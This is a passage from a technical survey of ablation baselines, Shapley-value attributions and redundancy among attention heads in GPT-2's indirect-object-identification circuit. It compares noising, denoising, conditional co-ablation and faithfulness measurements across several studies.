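Under zero ablation, B alone gives a total of 2, which produces no performance, so B needs A. Under mean ablation, A still contributes its average of 2 when it is off, so B alone brings the total to 4, which is enough for full performance. The ranking of the two heads reverses, and their relationship changes from synergy to redundancy, although the network and the prompt are the same.

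Both answers are valid. Zero ablation scores A on its entire output, while mean ablation scores it only on the amount above its average.

The resampling row assumes that the replacements for A and B come from different prompts. If they come from the same prompt, and A and B always have high outputs on the same prompts, then v(∅) rises to 1 and the second difference rises to +0.5. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to take the replacements for all the ablated heads from one prompt or from several.

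Optimal ablation gives both heads a score of zero because replacing either one with a large enough constant gives full performance on every prompt. This score is reasonable if the task never requires the model to distinguish between prompts. On the IOI task, the correct name changes from prompt to prompt, so no constant can supply it.

### Coalitions far from the intact model

These differences grow when heads are ablated together. A removal effect replaces only one head out of 144, whereas the Shapley value averages over contexts in which other heads are also off. Only about a tenth of its weight falls on contexts with 14 or fewer of those heads off. In the rest, replacement values make up a large part of the input to later layers.

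The baseline determines which coalitions are most abnormal. Under zero ablation, the most abnormal is probably the empty coalition, in which every head is ablated. Under resampling from a single matched prompt, the empty coalition's attention outputs are consistent with each other because they all come from the same sentence. The most abnormal coalitions are then the mixed ones, in which some heads carry information about one set of names and the rest about another.

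In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads on 1,000 IOI prompts by replacing their outputs with those from a matched prompt in which all the names were new. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating just the circuit lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

The reason is that the other 118 heads have opposite effects in the two contexts. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is running and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is off. If we treat the circuit and these 118 heads as two players, the heads have a Shapley value of (1.44 − 1.08)/2 = 0.18, which doesn't match their effect in either context.

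If the intact model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating every head left almost no preference between the two names, but ablating only the circuit left a clear preference for the wrong one. Conflicting information is a plausible cause. A Shapley value gives this artificial state as much weight as the intact model, which is hard to justify if the goal is to explain normal behaviour.

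One remedy is to give more weight to contexts in which most heads are running, but this gives up efficiency. With two heads, let w be the weight on the context where the other head is on, and 1 − w the weight on the context where it is off. Each head then scores 1 − w in the OR game and w in the AND game, so the two heads' scores add up to 1 in both games only if w = 1/2. The weighted score still satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity, because it is an average of contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the context. Running each head with a probability other than 1/2 also gives up the Banzhaf value's 2-efficiency.

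The scores satisfy a weaker form of efficiency if a researcher removes heads in random order, stops after K removals and counts every later contribution as zero. They then add up to v(N) minus the average performance with K random heads removed, so the total measures the effect of moderate damage instead of complete ablation.

Switching to a scheme that stays near the intact model lowers the scores of redundant heads most, because such a scheme, like Bair and colleagues' sparse ablations, rarely switches off all of a head's substitutes together.

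Choosing contexts by which heads are off, instead of how many, avoids this conflict. Wang and colleagues searched for backup heads this way, and Gong and colleagues compare each head's effect before and after removing a chosen group. This method gives up symmetry as well as efficiency, since two interchangeable heads can score differently if only one is in the chosen group. It also requires a good guess about which group to remove.

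### Why noising and denoising disagree

Noising and denoising usually take their replacement values from a matched prompt, so the choice of prompt sets the baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out how that choice affects the gap between the noising and denoising scores.

Let Y(x, m) be the performance when component M has the activation it would have on prompt m and everything that bypasses M comes from prompt x. The bypass consists of the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in M's layer. Later layers recompute their outputs in every run. If a is the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, then

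- noising score = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)
- denoising score = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′)
- interaction = Y(a, a) − Y(a′, a) − Y(a, a′) + Y(a′, a′)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the third, so noising equals denoising plus interaction. The interaction is a second difference between two players, M and its bypass, so a negative value means M contributes less when the rest of the model has the clean input.

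They also prove a limit on its size. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in M's output and in the bypass between the two prompts, and let Ψ be the function that converts the residual stream into performance. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ)

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. Let s be the fraction of the way M has moved between its two activations, and t the same fraction for the bypass. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it equals the mixed second derivative in s and t, integrated over the parallelogram. The interaction is zero if either M or the bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their effects add.

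The two scores should therefore agree when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by each score and compared the rankings.

| Task | Rank correlation between noising and denoising |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| IOI, new names | 0.509 |

The two IOI rows are the most informative because they share the same model, heads and task and differ only in the corrupted prompt. In larger models the correlation was even lower, at 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

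The bound permits a large interaction when the prompts are far apart, but does not guarantee one. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

Corrupted prompts that are close to the originals can make the scores agree, but they can also hide important heads. When the names are swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so replacing an induction head's output presumably leaves much of the signal about the repetition in place. Noising then ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. When the corrupted prompt uses new names with no repetition, one of these heads ranks second.

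Many benchmarks use Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A method can therefore do well on those 99 models without handling redundancy between a component and the rest of the network.

### Which heads each score misses

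The scores for individual IOI heads show what the disagreement means. These come from the experiment with new names.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | +1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | +1.06 |
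| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 | 0.54 | +0.54 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.00 | 0.45 | +0.45 |

Noising understates the importance of the heads that write the answer. L9H9 ranks 1st under denoising but 12th under noising, and ablating L9H6 improves performance. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank 4th to 12th under denoising but 15th to 128th under noising.

Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. It ranks only one of the circuit's nine induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads in its top 26, while noising ranks all nine there. Restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run can recover little of the logit difference, because the name-mover heads can copy only names in the corrupted prompt, which contains neither the right answer nor the wrong one.

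Averaging the two scores gives a head's Shapley value in the two-player game against its bypass, which is not the same as its Shapley value among all 144 heads. The averages are 1.43 for L9H9, 0.60 for L8H6, 0.55 for L5H5, 0.30 for L10H10, 0.27 for L3H0 and 0.23 for L4H11. All are clearly above zero, so even an average over two contexts avoids the worst omissions of both methods.

A negative interaction does not identify a head's substitute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that turning off the three name movers changed the removal effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 by less than 0.02, even though these are three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. Among the other backups, the removal effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 rose from −0.36 to +0.24, so L11H2 changed from a harmful head to a helpful one.

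These results seem to conflict with the strong redundancy that Gong and colleagues report between the name movers and the eight backups. The conflict is partly a matter of emphasis. The backups do become more important as a group, since their eight changes in removal effect add up to about 1.06, but L11H2 accounts for more than half of that total. The baseline may also contribute, because Gong and colleagues define ablation as setting a head's contribution to zero. But the prompts also differ, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

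The results are clearer for pairs of one early head and one S-inhibition head. In all 36 pairs, ablating both heads did less damage than the two separate ablations combined, as expected when one head depends on the other's output.

### Measurements of baseline sensitivity

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the experimental set-up for the complete IOI circuit. They measured faithfulness as the share of the intact model's logit difference that the circuit keeps, which is the circuit's value of v divided by v(N). Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% by replacing each head's output with its mean over prompts with new names, except at the token positions where the circuit uses that head.

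Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation. Ablating the heads outside the circuit at every position, while leaving the circuit's own heads fully intact, also lowered faithfulness. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised faithfulness, in one version to a median well above 100%. Some combinations of these choices gave negative faithfulness.

Averaging over more prompts gave higher faithfulness, likely because a mean over only a few prompts still carries traces of the names in them. With only one prompt, mean ablation is the same as resampling.

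Miller and colleagues also show that the baseline can change which circuit is correct. They studied a compiled transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input. The edge is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling, because the resampled replacement contains the same positions. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resampling but compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation, so three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same baseline for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

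A circuit in a real model can also look fairly good or very poor depending on what replaces the rest of the model. Li and Janson compared the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with the best circuits from an automated search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-found one. Under the other baselines, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower.

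In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report more reassuring results from five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, tested on six tasks. They ablated whole circuits with zeros and then with means, and compared the drops in accuracy. The two sets of drops correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits made of individual neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons.

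This is good evidence that some broad conclusions survive a change of baseline, but weaker evidence about scores for individual heads. Li and Subramani selected each circuit once and then ablated it both ways, so they did not test whether a different baseline would have led to different components. Removing a whole circuit can also reduce accuracy so much that the exact replacement hardly matters. Li and Janson provide more direct evidence by comparing rankings of single components, and they found a correlation of 0.59 between removal effects under zero and counterfactual ablation.

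Vaidyanathan and colleagues directly compared mean ablation with resampling for interactions between MLP layers. On the greater-than task, they measured the damage from ablating layers together minus the sum of the damages from ablating them separately, first with mean ablation and then with resampling. Both the mean and the resampled activations came from prompts whose first year ends in 01.

| Pair of layers | Mean ablation | Resampling |
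|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

Every pair's interaction has the same sign under both baselines, and most differ little in size. But one baseline is the average of the kind of activation that the other inserts, so the two are closely related, and zero ablation would have been a harder test.

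They do not repeat this comparison for the IOI heads. Aghilar and colleagues note that the choice of background distribution defines what their interaction scores measure, and they include sensitivity checks. But most direct comparisons concern whole circuits or single ablations. There is little evidence on whether a Shapley ranking of language-model heads would hold under a different baseline. Comparing rankings across papers is therefore risky, since papers use different baselines. For example, Ghorbani and Zou replaced filters with their means, while Held and Yang multiplied head outputs by zero.

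### What a study should report

Readers need to know more than the name of the baseline. For a mean, they need to know which prompts it was computed over, how many there were and whether each token position had its own mean. For resampling, they need to know whether all the ablated heads took their replacement activations from the same prompt. For optimised constants, they need to know whether the researchers tuned them once or separately for each coalition.

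A study that uses prompt pairs should state how the two prompts differ, because the ablation doesn't remove information they share. On the IOI task, swapping the names tests for different information than using new names.

The choice of metric can change the sign of a score. Ablating a negative name mover usually raises the logit difference, so its removal effect is negative. Li and Janson instead measure how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. Ablation can't reduce this distance below the intact model's value of zero, so the same head has a positive score.

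The averaging method also affects the scores. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher faithfulness by averaging the percentages for each prompt than by dividing one average by another. The middle half of the results across prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, a spread that an average alone would hide.

Finally, a study should report the distribution of coalitions, including any point at which the researcher stopped removing heads. A plot of average performance against the number of heads removed would show how much of the score comes from models that no longer work. This plot needs no new measurements if the researcher has already sampled coalitions of every size. Repeating the joint ablations for a few important groups with a second, quite different baseline would take little more compute, and would show whether two heads that appear to be substitutes under the first baseline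 still do under the second.

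## Tests on circuits with redundant heads

Ablating heads one at a time underestimates the importance of eight known backup heads on the IOI task. A method based on joint ablation should rank these heads higher, or at least show that they can substitute for the name movers. Two 2026 papers come closest to testing this. Aghilar and colleagues ablated every combination of ten IOI heads. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers first and then looked for heads whose effect had grown.

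### Recording the extremes instead of the average

Aghilar and colleagues take a head's contribution in every context and describe it with three numbers:

- Uniqueness is the smallest contribution in any context.
- Redundancy is the restoration effect minus the smallest contribution.
- Synergy is the largest contribution minus the restoration effect.

The three add up to the largest contribution. For a pair of heads, synergy is the largest positive second difference across all contexts, and redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative one.

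| Component | Restoration effect | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head in the OR game | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Head in the AND game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head in the sum game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant backup B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Voter in the majority game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Name mover in the simplified IOI circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The definition gives the desired result in the first four rows but not in the last two, where the voter and the name mover have a redundancy of zero even though another component can replace either one. By this definition, a head is redundant only if it contributes something alone and less alongside other components. A name mover contributes nothing alone because it needs an S-inhibition head.

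The pair scores fix this problem. The two name movers have a pair redundancy of 1 and a pair synergy of 0, while two voters score 1 on both. Most heads in a transformer depend on earlier ones, so the pair scores are the safer way to measure redundancy.

### The three-way XOR

Aghilar and colleagues justify the extra numbers with a theorem about three-way XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its three input bits are 1. The bits are the players, and a coin flip replaces each missing bit. The average output is 1/2 if any bit is missing and the correct answer, 0 or 1, if all three are present. So apart from the constant, the only nonzero Möbius term is the triple's, which is +1/2 or −1/2.

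According to the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap score every pair 0, and the Shapley interaction index scores every pair +1/4 or −1/4, depending on the bits. The paper's own method gives each bit a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

The zeros are correct only if Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are run at order 3, where the triple gets its own score, which shows the interaction. At order 2, each pair's score has an absolute value of 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 under Faith-Shap.

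The comparison also mixes two value functions. The pair indices use the model's output, while uniqueness, redundancy and synergy use its squared error. The error falls only when all three bits are present, so under squared error the XOR is a three-player AND game with value 1/2. The Shapley interaction index would then be +1/4 for every pair on every input, which correctly indicates synergy.

The theorem shows that pair scores can hide or distort a three-way interaction, but Aghilar and colleagues say it is not a universal impossibility result. The majority vote is a better argument for separate synergy and redundancy scores, since its pairs really are synergistic in one context and redundant in another.

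They also trained small networks on data with known structure. One dataset had eight inputs, including a redundant pair, a synergistic pair and a synergistic triple. Their estimates of uniqueness correlated with the true roles at 0.98, and their estimates of pair synergy at 0.91. For redundancy, which matters most for finding backups, the correlations were only 0.19 for single inputs and 0.26 for pairs.

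### Ten heads and 1,024 coalitions

For the IOI experiment, Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, one duplicate-token head and one previous-token head. The ten include none of the eight documented backup heads. They measured the logit difference for all 1,024 coalitions, using mean ablation and five sets of 30 prompts. This took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

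The paper does not state clearly what happened to the other 134 heads. The scores suggest that those heads kept running. L9H9 has a restoration effect of −0.05 in this experiment and −0.53 in a second one with 26 heads, while L8H6 has 0.47 in the first and 0.02 in the second. If every head outside the coalition had been off in both experiments, restoring L9H9 alone would have been the same intervention each time and should have given similar results.

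| Head | Role | Restoration effect | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

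Aghilar and colleagues conclude that first-order patching nearly misses L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11, which have large synergy scores. By first-order patching they mean a head's individual score, which they call its mean-ablation patching score. But their formula is v(∅) − v({h}), where v is a loss, so it gives a restoration effect. They report no removal effects, although these could be calculated from their 1,024 measurements. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary single ablation misses these heads.

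The simplified IOI circuit predicts the near-zero restoration effects of the name movers, since all four S-inhibition heads are off. The S-inhibition heads do have an effect when restored alone, presumably because the backup name movers outside the ten are running and can use their signal.

L9H6 has by far the highest redundancy in the table, at 1.37. Aghilar and colleagues interpret this as the behaviour of a backup, but Wang and colleagues classified L9H6 as one of the three main name movers. The score also comes mostly from harm, because L9H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21 in its worst context. A backup that another head has made unnecessary would add nothing, so its uniqueness would be 0. If L9H6 never did harm, its redundancy could not exceed its restoration effect of 0.15.

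### Which roles are redundant

The pair scores are more informative. The table gives their averages for four combinations of roles in the ten-head and 26-head experiments.

| Pair | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
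| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The caption of the ten-head table describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but the table's figures show the opposite for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. With 26 heads, the name movers become slightly more redundant than synergistic, but that group includes a fourth head, L10H10, which Wang and colleagues listed as a backup. This would fit Gong and colleagues' finding that the three name movers show no redundancy until the backups are ablated with them.

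The last two rows do agree with the known circuit. S-inhibition heads depend on the signal from induction heads, while duplicate-token and induction heads provide the same information by two routes.

Single-head redundancy scores identify backups poorly in the larger experiment. The highest scores, 3.07 and 2.70, belong to the two negative name movers. The 26 heads include five documented backups, which score between 0.02 and 0.19, and four of these are among the nine lowest. All five have negative restoration effects, so they have no contribution of their own to lose when other heads are running. The 26 heads form 67 million coalitions, too many to measure, so the scores come from a sample that may miss the most extreme contexts. The true redundancy scores could therefore be higher.

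Relying on extremes has other drawbacks. Aghilar and colleagues show that if every coalition's value is accurate to within ε, uniqueness is accurate to within 2ε, and redundancy and synergy to within 4ε. With ten heads, each extreme comes from one context out of 512, so a single unusual combination of heads can determine a score. Random errors also tend to push the extremes further apart.

The paper reports checking the effect of the baseline on both tabular data and images, but gives figures only for the tabular data. Replacing missing inputs with values resampled from the data, instead of uniformly random ones, changed redundancy by 0.10 on average and synergy by 0.11. On the dataset with eight inputs, the changes were 0.18 and 0.19. For the IOI heads, dropping a head or swapping it for another with the same role barely changed the ranking of roles, but the paper reports no results for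 another baseline.

### Ablating the name movers first

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation (CoAx) to answer the narrower question of which heads become important once a particular group is removed. The analyst has to supply that group, called the primary set. On the IOI task, the primary set is the three name movers, and the other 141 heads are the candidates.

1. Ablate each candidate in the intact model and record how all the logits change.
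2. Ablate the whole primary set.
3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the further change.
4. Score the candidate by the size of the second change minus the size of the first.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance over all possible next tokens, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, and its size under this measure is also zero.

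Their proof that scores from the intact model can miss a dormant backup uses a very small network. Let q be 1 while the primary set is running and 0 otherwise, and let b be the backup's activation, normally 1. The network adds q + (1 − q)b to the logit of the right answer. When q is 1, neither ablating b nor changing it slightly has any effect, so these tests can't distinguish the backup from a head connected to nothing. When q is 0, the network adds b to the logit.

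They also prove what the second ablation adds. Let P be the primary set and D(T) the damage from ablating a group T. The effect of ablating candidate u after P is D(P plus u) − D(P). If we write both quantities as sums of OR terms, every term without u cancels, which leaves

effect of u after ablating P = Σ over R inside P of I_OR(R plus u)

The term with R empty is u's removal effect in the intact model. The growth in u's effect is therefore the sum of the OR terms that link u to at least one primary head. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such terms, and two ablations give their sum.

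The number of ablations grows only linearly with the number of candidates, regardless of how many heads are in the primary set. The IOI search takes 283 runs over the prompts, while measuring just the pair terms separately would take 567. On one GPU, scoring all the heads takes about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

The seven terms can still cancel in the sum. The final score compares sizes, so it equals the size of the sum only for a perfectly dormant head. It also ignores direction, so a head that starts to promote the wrong name can score as highly as a real backup.

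### How well the backups stand out

Gong and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | Uses the primary set? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Effect after ablating the name movers | Yes | 0.758 |
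| Growth from pair terms only | Yes | 0.927 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAx | Yes | 0.941 |

These figures come from the body of the paper, which reports a best intact-model score of 0.665 and the result for each set of prompts, but the abstract gives that score as 0.815.

This is the clearest evidence that joint ablation can find what single ablation misses. The comparison between 0.758 and 0.941 is especially useful because both scores use the same damaged model. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model filters out heads that were already important before the damage.

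The correlation score does almost as well without any ablation, by picking out heads that are active on the same prompts as the name movers. Part of its success comes from depth, since all eight backup heads are in layers 9 to 11. Among the heads in those layers, its AUC drops to 0.776, while CoAx's is 0.909.

CoAx has an AUC of 0.941, but its top eight heads include only four of the eight backups, and its top 20 include six. With so few backups, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.885 to 0.986.

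The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers, which is how CoAx looks for them. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without ablating the name movers, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five such heads, three of them documented backups. On this list, CoAx's AUC was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

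The AUC for the backups depends heavily on the choice of primary set. Among 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, effect on the output and depth gave an average AUC of 0.40. Starting from the S-inhibition heads gave 0.69. The high score is therefore not a general consequence of damaging the model. An incomplete set was less of a problem, since a single name mover gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74.

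They also repeated the search with four baselines:

| Score | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| CoAx | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

CoAx does well under all four types of ablation. Zero ablation, the paper's default, is the least favourable to single ablation. The gap between CoAx and single ablation narrows from 0.34 under zero ablation to 0.22 under mean ablation.

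### Whether these heads do the repair

Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, although they had been adding 2.52 to it directly. The surviving heads made up most of the loss by increasing their direct contributions. The eight documented backups account for only about half of that increase, rising from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads account for the rest, rising from −0.77 to +0.39. Some of their rise may come from the negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

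To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they froze CoAx's top eight heads instead, and by 0.27 on average when they froze eight random heads. But it fell by 1.36 when they froze the top eight heads from the gradient-based score, even though none of these is a documented backup. A large drop shows that the frozen heads helped compensate for the ablation, but not that they are backup name movers.

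The heads CoAx selects also change less on the task itself than the documented backups do. Turning off the name movers raises the average effect of ablating one backup from 0.05 to 0.10, and the average effect of ablating one of CoAx's eight heads from 0.11 to 0.14. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found that some backups hardly respond. CoAx measures changes in the whole output, so some of the heads it selects may respond in ways that have little to do with choosing between the two names.

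Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads complete the circuit. They measured how much ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference in the full model and in a model running only the circuit. The difference between these two drops is the circuit's incompleteness. Adding CoAx's eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. (These figures are again from the paper's body. The abstract gives a reduction from 0.75 to 0.21.) Adding eight heads chosen by their effect after the name movers are ablated reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of those eight is a documented backup.

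Finally, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with CoAx's eight heads and compared the result with ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences differed by an average of 0.99 per prompt, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced CoAx's. Gong and colleagues call this a close match, but the gap seems large relative to the intact logit difference of 2.57. The output probabilities matched better, with a divergence from the documented ablation of 0.17 for CoAx's heads and 0.47 for random ones.

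Taken together, CoAx is good at ranking backups above other heads, but its top eight are only a rough replacement for the documented eight.

### Other tasks and models

There is no known list of correct answers beyond the IOI backup heads, so Gong and colleagues ablated a primary set, then froze each head and used the extra loss as a measure of how much that head repairs. They tested four kinds of primary set with three forms of prompt. CoAx's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The correlation was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, and close to zero for duplicate-token heads.

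They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeating a random sequence of tokens. The primary set was each model's top four induction heads. They ablated these four together with ten heads chosen by CoAx, and compared the damage with that from ablating the same four with ten random heads. CoAx's heads did more damage in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average across model families.

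Random heads are a weak baseline, though. Removing the ten heads with the largest individual effects (single ablation) did 4.2 times as much damage as removing random heads, and removing the best gradient-based selection did 6.9 times as much. CoAx's lead over single ablation also depends on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was 22.5 for CoAx and 3.2 for single ablation. Without that model, the averages are about 3.6 for CoAx and 4.4 for single ablation. Joint damage on this task may depend more on heads that are already important in the intact model than on dormant backups.

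Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, ablated groups of heads in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed five models pictures of unusually coloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. They then swapped activations between this question and one about the colour in the picture, one head at a time, and identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads as important for answering from general knowledge.

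Setting all of these heads to zero at the last token changed the answer from the usual colour to the one in the picture in 68% to 96% of cases, counting only cases where the intact model had answered both questions correctly. When the question was about the picture, the same ablation changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers. The heads therefore have a specific function, and ablating them did not cause a general failure.

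An answer flips once the total change in the logit difference is large enough, so twenty independent heads could together flip an answer that none could flip alone. A high flip rate for the group therefore does not establish redundancy, even if no single head could flip the same answers. Comparing the joint change in the logit difference with the sum of the individual changes would show whether the heads are redundant. The selection also began with one-head interventions, so the group would exclude heads that show no effect individually.

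### Conditional and averaged scores

CoAx compares a head's effect in two contexts, with and without a chosen group of other heads. The Shapley value doesn't require choosing a group, but it averages the head's effect over all contexts, including those two, and a backup head may have no effect in most of them.

The amount of dilution can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a backup head contributes 1 when a particular set of *a* earlier heads is on and all *p* primary heads are off, and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley value is the probability that, in a random ordering, it joins after all the earlier heads and before all the primaries, which is a! p! / (a + p + 1)!.

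| Earlier heads needed | Primary heads | Growth after ablating the primaries | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.007 |

The real IOI circuit is less extreme because its earlier heads can partly replace one another. Still, even after a million evaluations, Hoeffding's inequality can't rule out that a Shapley value of 0.05 is entirely sampling error. CoAx needs only 283 evaluations.

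The advantage disappears when the analyst does not know what to ablate. If eight heads are perfect substitutes and six are ablated, removing just one of the remaining two has no effect. CoAx finds the eighth head only if the primary set contains the other seven. Each of the eight has a Shapley value of 0.125, whichever heads the analyst suspects. Gong and colleagues treat the choice of the primary set as a separate problem. That choice was easy on the IOI task, where the name movers make the three largest direct contributions to the answer, but perfect substitutes need not make the largest direct contributions.

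No published study appears to test whether Shapley values rank the documented backups above other heads. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx with removal effects, gradients and correlations, but not with Shapley values. Aghilar and colleagues' 1,024 measurements would give exact Shapley values for ten heads, but none of them is a documented backup.

Gong and colleagues' figures are enough to calculate Shapley values for whole groups of heads, with the three name movers as one player, the eight backups as another, and every other head running. Ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, ablating the backups lowers it by 0.30, and ablating both lowers it by 1.30. The name movers therefore contribute 0.28 when the backups are on and 1.00 when they are off, which gives a Shapley value of 0.64. The backups contribute 0.30 and 1.02, which gives 0.66. Both values are more than twice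 the effect of ablating that group alone, but the groups remain nearly equal, so averaging corrects the size of the scores without changing their order. It is still unknown whether averaging would also rank the individual backups above the other heads.
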